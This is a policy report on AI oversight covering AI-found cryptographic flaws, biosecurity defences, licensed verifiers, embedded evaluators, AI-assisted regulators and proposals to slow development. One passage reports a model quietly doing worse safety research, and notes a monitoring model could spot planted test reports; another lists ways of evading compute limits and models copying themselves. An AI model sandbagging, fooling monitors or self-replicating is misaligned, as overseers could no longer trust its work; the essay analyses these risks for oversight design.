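In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that online security relies on, while they were testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, system owners cannot fix them by correcting a line of code and have to replace the affected methods wherever they use them.

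The companies told the US government about the discoveries before they told the public. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

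Neither the government nor the companies named the affected methods, so other people guessed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects several guesses. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are among the most widely used methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem also covered the older RSA method. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the silence causes panic, and that upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and to have NIST, which sets the civilian standards, speak for it instead of the NSA.

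The replacement will take much longer than the PHP repair. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Google's target is 2029, and an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. A regional water company will probably need years, since even two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong need months.

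Some of the harm can no longer be undone. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can decrypt it. New encryption protects future messages but not those already copied.

Replacement standards are available because NIST, concerned about quantum computers, began looking for them in 2016 and published the first in August 2024. If it had waited for the warning of December 2026 and worked at the same pace, the standards would have arrived in about 2034. The preparation helped against a threat its planners did not have in mind, which is a good argument for general defences that do not depend on predicting the next attack.

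The new methods may have limits too. Otto reports that Anthropic also published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research did not break them in practice, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. According to the joint statement, this work is unrelated to the other discoveries, which do not affect the new standards. Even so, organisations should build systems that let them change the encryption method again without replacing the rest of the system.

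The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A pause would leave fewer dangerous secrets for a spy to steal from an AI company, but it would also leave defenders without warning if a foreign laboratory made the same discovery. The companies' argument looks stronger, because the weaknesses had always existed and two laboratories had found them independently within a few months. However, it depends on both companies keeping the details secure until other organisations have protected themselves.

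### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

Criminals already hack for a living, but very few people have carried out biological attacks. The urgency of biological defence therefore depends partly on how much AI helps people without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

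Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the true rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

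The trial's result is much less alarming than AISI's study of written virology instructions, probably because a model that answers questions gives little help with manual skill. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 can complete far longer tasks, so the result doesn't establish the effect of current models. It does suggest that governments had some time to prepare, which matters because biological defences take a long time to build.

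### Stopping dangerous orders

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. In synthesis screening, the company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that anyone ordering a dangerous sequence has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is one of the few ways a small number of businesses can block an attack before it begins.

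The United States had no general law requiring screening at the start of 2026. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules within 90 days, but the White House had not published one by the end of the year. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require sellers to screen. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Companies in the main industry group, which say they account for about 80% of the market, already screen their orders, so a careful attacker would look for a seller outside the group.

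Screening can fail even at companies that do it. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test arranged with the FBI. A buyer would need considerable skill to turn the fragments into a working virus, but the suppliers should have noticed them.

Screening software can at least improve quickly. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Many of the new versions got past the screening programs. The researchers privately told the programs' makers, and after an update the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This was more like the PHP case than a vaccine campaign,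 because the defenders only had to update software at a limited number of companies. However, an update cannot recover anything dangerous that a supplier has already shipped.

### Detecting and surviving an outbreak

Pathogen surveillance looks for signs of disease in hospitals, among travellers and in waste water. Most routine tests search for known organisms. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect a new or altered pathogen, but it costs more and its results are harder to interpret. A hospital project in London used it to identify the cause of severe lung infections within about six hours, and in 2024 the UK government announced plans to extend it to up to 30 sites.

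Detecting an outbreak early is valuable for the same reason that keeping delays short is valuable in rule-making. Suppose an outbreak has infected 100 people when doctors notice it, and cases double every week. After 100 days without any control, there would be about two million cases. If surveillance had detected the outbreak three weeks earlier, there would be about 250,000 cases at the end of the same 100 days of work. Real outbreaks would grow more slowly because people would change their behaviour and governments would intervene.

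Funding for surveillance has been unstable. The White House proposed cutting the US waste-water programme from about $125 million to $25 million for fiscal 2026. Britain committed about £1.5 billion a year to biological security in its 2023 strategy, though that sum covers much more than surveillance. Laboratories can also take much longer to build than planned. In 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that the estimated cost of a new high-security laboratory campus at Harlow had risen from £530 million to £3.2 billion and its completion date had slipped from 2021 to 2036.

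Stockpiles protect people while scientists develop treatments. Masks work against most airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet, so a government can buy them without knowing which pathogen will come. They are useful in the first weeks of an outbreak only if the government has already bought them. In early 2020 the American stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health officials thought a severe pandemic might require. Its fiscal 2024 budget of about $980 million also had to pay for medicines and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and other threats.

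Vaccines are much more specific, and the fastest large effort in history still took most of a year. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first American volunteer received a trial vaccine nine weeks later. Britain authorised its first vaccine on 2 December. Half of British adults had received two doses by June 2021, about 17 months after the sequence's publication. Designing the vaccine was quick, and AI can probably make it quicker, but most of the time went on clinical trials, manufacturing and injections.

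Since 2021 the G7 countries have supported a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. This would require factories, trial networks and trained staff to be in place before the threat appears. Britain signed a ten-year agreement with the mRNA vaccine company Moderna in 2022. The resulting factory opened in 2025 and can make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. In August 2025 the US health department instead wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, arguing that other types of vaccine were safer and more broadly effective. Many vaccine scientists disagreed, partly because mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus.

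### Which defences can wait

The evidence from both fields supports the argument for stronger defences, but the required timing varies.

| Defence | Time to produce it | Time to reach the people who need it | Who owns the weak points | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (PHP) | 71 days from the report of an attack | Days for large hosts; longer for many others | Millions of server owners | Theft of data |
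| New encryption | About 8 years for the first standards | Until 2030 for US federal agencies | Every organisation that uses the old methods | Copying of old messages |
| DNA screening update | Months | Fast where sellers already screen | DNA suppliers | Delivery of dangerous material |
| COVID-19 vaccine | About 11 months | About 17 months to give half of British adults two doses | Governments, manufacturers and clinics | Deaths and lasting illness |

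Defences can be developed after an AI capability appears when the fix is software, a few companies can install it for many users, and most of the damage is recoverable. PHP on large hosting services met these conditions fairly well, and so does the software that screens DNA orders. In such cases, early access to a model can give defenders enough time if someone pays for fixing flaws as well as finding them. The problem does not divide simply into cyber and biology, because encryption is software and still took years to prepare.

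Governments and companies have to build a defence in advance when making or distributing it takes longer than the adaptation buffer and the harm is hard to reverse. This applies to vaccine factories, stocks of masks, surveillance networks and replacement encryption. It also applies to routine computer maintenance, such as keeping an inventory of software and making backups.

These advance defences are harder to fund because a successful one may go unused for years. The purpose of a PHP fix is obvious when it is released, but a warehouse of masks can look like waste until an outbreak starts. The United States distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

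## Outside assessors, AI-assisted oversight and slower development

Vaccine factories, new encryption and a much larger testing agency would all take years to build. In the meantime, a government can let outside organisations do much of the checking, or give its own staff AI tools so each person can do more. It can also try to slow AI development.

### Licensed verifiers

In June 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations", and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls these organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could, for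 example, pay market salaries and replace an outdated test without formal rule-making.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes verification as a middle ground between letting companies assess themselves and having the government do it. Illinois requires outside audits but does not license the auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

In July the sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only the largest developers would need a licensed verifier. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.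 A new under secretary of commerce, rather than CAISI, would issue the licences.

The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the response. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend all or part of the model's development, release or internal use. Officials had no such power in June, when they used an export law against Fable.

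The hardest part of the job would be applying the bill's standard, which accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $1 billion a year and the model passes, but at one in 1,000 the expected cost is $10 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. A private firm would still have to make this judgment, which many voters would expect an elected government to make.

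The system would also start slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials met their deadline, the largest developers might not need a verifier until mid-2028 or later. The rules would also have to go through the public comment procedure, which Pahlka says takes four years on average. Once the system was running, though, a report every six months would keep up with new models much better than a fixed technical rule.

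House committees received the bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Who chooses and who pays

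Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its own verifier. For the yearly audits, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. It leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulation. But a verifier paid the same fee whatever it finds would still want the developer to hire it again, and the developer could choose a lenient firm even if most licensed firms were strict.

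Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, wants verifiers to compete in an open market. Competition usually improves a service because customers leave a supplier that does bad work. But here the developer is the customer, and other people suffer if the verifier does bad work.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment that changed this arrangement. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

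The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. The government could easily copy part of it by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the verifiers itself. The second measurement would be harder to copy, because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas anyone with the right instrument can check the smoke from a chimney.

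The FRONTIER Act does include a version of the second check, since the under secretary could order a new assessment to validate an earlier one. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its recommendations for the right corrections, but this penalty might come only after a disaster. Victims would have little other recourse, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms could insure themselves well enough to do the work without some protection, but full immunity from property damage claims also removes a reason to be careful.

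### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers have given outside assessors access without waiting for Congress. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would receive access like an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

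In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law, if Congress passes it |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Everything reasonably necessary |
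| Publication | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays | Developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Redaction | Narrow passages | Confidential information | Developer redacts; officials can read the original |

Inside access can reveal what a public report leaves out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate, but only readers of the private version could know how close the estimate was to two.

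Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research got the conclusions without most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head in Britain replied in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declining to supply the full report because it could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to take METR's word, which is better than taking Anthropic's but still leaves a legislature without the evidence. A law could give officials the full report while keeping it from competitors.

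SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

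The complaint about size has weakened. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, several times the American testing centre's yearly budget. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, most recently about whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, so its social ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority still stands. An evaluator that can publish an unwelcome finding has some influence over a company that cares about its reputation, but it cannot make the company do anything.

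Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one partner, but the partnership gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy, which a nonprofit without such a contract would not have.

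### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on private assessors for decades. It lets manufacturers' employees approve many parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that people and organisations outside the agency did more than 90% of its certification work. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing in 2019 that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

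Elwell was testifying because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and Boeing did not give the FAA the test result.

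The employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. It also documented cases in which these employees raised concerns inside Boeing that never reached the FAA.

Some information reached the FAA but not all the staff who needed it. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators they had not known. An AI developer could cause a similar problem by connecting a model to new tools after the verifier had finished its report. The FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to send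 the government a supplement within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer hold, but the verifier first has to learn about the change.

METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed than Boeing's delegates were, because METR pays them and decides their promotions. Congress tried to make aviation delegates more independent with a 2020 law that prohibited managers from interfering with them and required the FAA to approve each one individually. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's revised arrangements were better but still left room for retaliation, for example through decisions on pay.

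Delegation also has a good record, since American airlines became extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. It worked as long as the agency could recognise a delegate's mistake. For the MAX, an office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing delegates. Licensed AI verifiers could similarly reduce the number of testers a government needs, but it would still need an office with testers skilled enough to judge the verifiers' methods.

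### An industry body

Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, may let the industry set up its own standards body. The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant, and owners of plants with poor grades pay more for insurance. The companies accepted this because another accident at any plant could have ended the industry.

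Even so, the institute needed the backing of a government regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board much harder, and the company's leaders left.

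AI companies have less reason to police one another than nuclear utilities did. Most utilities had a local monopoly and lost nothing when another company's plant ran well. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and one might gain from the other's accident. A body of American companies would also have no influence over the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. It could still develop useful shared definitions, such as a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because the companies have little to gain from disagreeing about them.

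### AI tools for overseers

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows why overseers need AI themselves. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records left after the first scan. At a minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them.

Governments have been slow to adopt such tools. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives evidence from the United States. Job advertisements from private employers were four times as likely to involve AI as those from public employers. The Defense Department had 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies had very few. These figures predate the current models, but most of the causes the paper gives are older than AI: too few technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, outdated computer systems, and officials who risk blame if a new tool fails and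 gain little if it works.

Vaintrob expects the gap in capabilities to widen even if an agency always stays the same amount of time behind. Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person eight hours, while the agency uses models from a year earlier that can do two-hour tasks. If these task lengths double every six months, then a year later the best models can do 32-hour tasks and the agency's models can do eight-hour tasks. The ratio is still four to one, but the range of task lengths that companies can automate and the agency can't has grown from six hours to 24.

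Vaintrob's best argument is that an agency that avoids AI for years may have to adopt it in the middle of a crisis, with less time for testing and security. Starting early lets an agency try a tool on routine work, find its faults and train people to use it. Vaintrob therefore recommends easier purchasing and better pay for technical staff now, plus emergency teams of experts who could help an agency that has waited too long.

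The measured gains from AI assistance are uneven. In a 2025 trial, the British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 public responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool saved a lot of work on a task very like reading incident reports. Gains in general office work are harder to find. When Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, staff reported saving time on some tasks, but the department found no firm evidence that they had become more productive. A testing agency would benefit most from help designing new evaluations, but AI models did that badly in METR's November update.

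An agency that uses AI to oversee AI also relies on the same kind of system it is judging. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A model that reads reports for a regulator could fail in a similar way, and the regulator would see fewer problems without knowing that any were missing.

To guard against this, the agency could test the AI by mixing 200 reports of known violations into the real ones. If the AI caught all 200, the rule of three would put its miss rate for similar violations below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The agency could also have a model from a second developer read the same reports, and have people check a random sample of those that both models passed. These precautions work well against carelessness and ordinary error, but less well against a model that can recognise the planted reports or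 two models with the same blind spot.

Vaintrob also warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to influence policy or evade oversight. A supplier can also fail an agency unintentionally. An agency that relied on Fable 5, for example, would have lost access to it for almost three weeks in June 2026. Agencies can reduce this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but that model would be a few months behind the leading ones.

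### The case for slowing down

Slower development would help every other part of oversight. By the lag formula, if capability took twice as long to double, a rule-maker would benefit as much as from writing the rule in half the time. Hospitals would also have more time to repair their software, and laboratories would have more time to prepare vaccines.

Slower development has support inside the industry. In September Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", and in early December he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. White describes the limit's purpose as keeping humans involved in AI development. Amodei had presented embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. The proposal would also benefit Anthropic commercially if a limit preserved the leading companies' advantage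 over smaller ones, though that does not make it wrong.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett imagines an international agreement that bans training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that makes dangerous models easier to train. People could keep using existing models. Barnett then describes 15 ways, sorted into four groups, that such an agreement could become impractical.

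| Group | What would go wrong | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing or new chips, or someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult for lost chips; possible for monitoring |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small sites, need less computing or find new methods; limits on research fail | Almost impossible once better methods exist; otherwise difficult |
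| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases one, or a model starts to run and copy itself without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies lobby, states refuse inspections or penalties, or power spreads to more countries | Difficult for dependence and shifts in power; possible for the rest |

The plan concentrates on training because it is much easier to detect than use of the finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity, while the finished model can run on a few chips. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A government that waits until a dangerous model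 exists would therefore have to watch almost everyone who might run it.

A limit on training would not stay effective by itself. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. After three years, it would need about 3,700 at the slow rate, which inspectors could still find, but less than one at the fast rate. An agreement meant to last for years would therefore have to restrict research as well, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

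Another difficulty is that Barnett's definition of a dangerous model covers models that can substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful successor. METR already attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. If today's models count as substantial help, the world has already passed one of the points that Barnett wants governments to keep it from reaching, and limits on training alone would come too late. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible when precautions impose little burden, but the uncertainty is a weaker reason to adopt burdensome ones.

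### A ban and its critics

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and like the FRONTIER Act it will lapse in January. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. In the same article, Reason argued that the full bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

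The most common objection to slowing AI development is that other countries would continue. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month American pause could put them ahead, and the world's most capable models would then come from companies that American officials cannot inspect. The real American lead is probably longer, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

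Barnett accepts that restraint has to be international. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so hostility alone doesn't rule out an agreement. But missiles are easier to count than chips, and the negotiations took years. The objection is strong against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a pause that rivals can verify.

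How easily a law can be enforced depends on what it forbids. Inspectors can measure how much computing is used, but the amount that matters changes every year. A ban on dangerous traits targets the danger directly, but officials would have to establish that a model has such a trait, and a clean test result cannot show that it has none. A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would be harder still to enforce, because even METR, with deep access to one company, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up research there.

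Slower development would also delay benefits. Defenders used Mythos to find thousands of flaws in important software, and a pause that began in 2025 would have left those flaws in place for longer. It would also have delayed the models that attackers now use, at least if it had covered China. Delays to medical treatments would be a clearer loss. Suppose a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a million lives. Counting only lives, the pause would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a pause might not reduce the danger at all if governments did nothing useful with the year.

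These objections apply more to pausing now than to preparing for a pause. Barnett's immediate recommendations are to track AI chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop ways of monitoring chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin exchanging information with China. These measures have drawbacks. Small companies that want to own chips might have to rent computing from a large provider instead, and monitoring equipment could leak trade secrets. But several would be useful even to a government that never intended to pause AI development. The United States already limits chip exports to China, for example, and it cannot enforce those limits without knowing where the chips go.

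## Policy packages built on the argument

Several organisations have proposed programmes that combine testing, biological defence and export controls, which belong to different parts of government. The first two parts of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, for example, cover rules for developers and a stronger CAISI. OpenAI then writes that strong institutions are "necessary, but they are not sufficient", and the third part extends the work to agencies in national security, public health, cybersecurity, science, diplomacy and economic policy. If testing always leaves some risk, a supporter can justify almost any policy that might reduce the remaining risk, but some of the policies in these programmes follow from that argument much more directly than others.

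### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI calls the first part "reverse federalism". States would write and try out rules, Congress would copy them into a national law, and that law would preempt (override) state laws on the same frontier safety risks. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report critical incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. States could still legislate on other AI matters, such as children's safety and electricity.

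A national copy of the state laws would not raise the standard much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while those that passed match what the industry was already doing. OpenAI, however, wants Congress to go further than the states, mainly by giving CAISI a formal role.

Under the second part, Congress would make CAISI permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official. CAISI would get looser hiring rules and access to classified computers. Once it had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer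 could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine developers periodically, including the models that developers use only internally.

The third part, the resilience plan, would give developers legal protection for sharing safety information with one another. Democratic governments would coordinate their rules and their responses to serious incidents. The United States would tighten export controls on advanced chips and invest in computing and energy. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Congress would also fund AI-enabled defences against biological and cyber attacks, and agencies would study further ideas, such as playbooks for containing a model.

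OpenAI does not estimate the cost of any of these proposals. In its paragraph on defence, it names no agency and sets no target, and it refers readers to its own cybersecurity plan for examples. The argument supports defence better than any other part of the programme, yet this part is also one of the vaguest.

### Preemption before measurement

In a provision-by-provision review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) found that the blueprint specifies preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the scheme depends on. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers both rely on the term. Such definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents,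 officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Khan's main worry is therefore that Congress could override state law before CAISI is ready. Congress can do so in a day, but CAISI needs years to develop its methods. Suppose Congress overrides the state laws in January 2027 and CAISI cannot run the new evaluations until January 2029. If no federal reporting duty applied in the meantime, California would miss about eight quarterly summaries of internal risk from each large developer.

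Congress could close much of this gap by copying the states' reporting duties into federal law immediately. Khan considers transparency the easiest part to start, since templates already exist. States would still lose the freedom to pass stronger laws while CAISI was building its tests.

The deadline also means that if five developers submit models in the same month and CAISI can finish only three evaluations in time, two models will reach the public before CAISI has finished testing them. As Khan points out, the requirement is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. But if developers had to wait until CAISI finished, an understaffed or politically directed agency could hold a model back indefinitely without giving a reason. Khan suggests a time-limited extension. One extra month, for example, would give CAISI a chance to finish and still give the developer a definite date.

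Khan also asks why CAISI should build up a private assessment industry at all. Governments license private assessors when officials have too many products to check themselves, as with cloud computing services. There are roughly five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments directly, and no assessor would depend on a developer's fee. But developers keep producing new versions and internal uses, and private firms can offer higher salaries than CAISI can. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might be reasonable.

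Incident reporting under the blueprint would miss most of what happens with open-weight models, because a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Better methods at CAISI wouldn't fix this, which is one of the better reasons to add a resilience plan to the regulatory scheme.

### A power to block releases

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and two days before the government forced Fable off the market. The framework covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a report on the remaining risk every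 six months.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

The biggest difference from OpenAI's plan is that Anthropic wants governments to have some way to block or deter dangerous releases. It offers a range of options. In one of them, an agency could act on any of four violations:

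- The developer has not published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own judgment of the risk.

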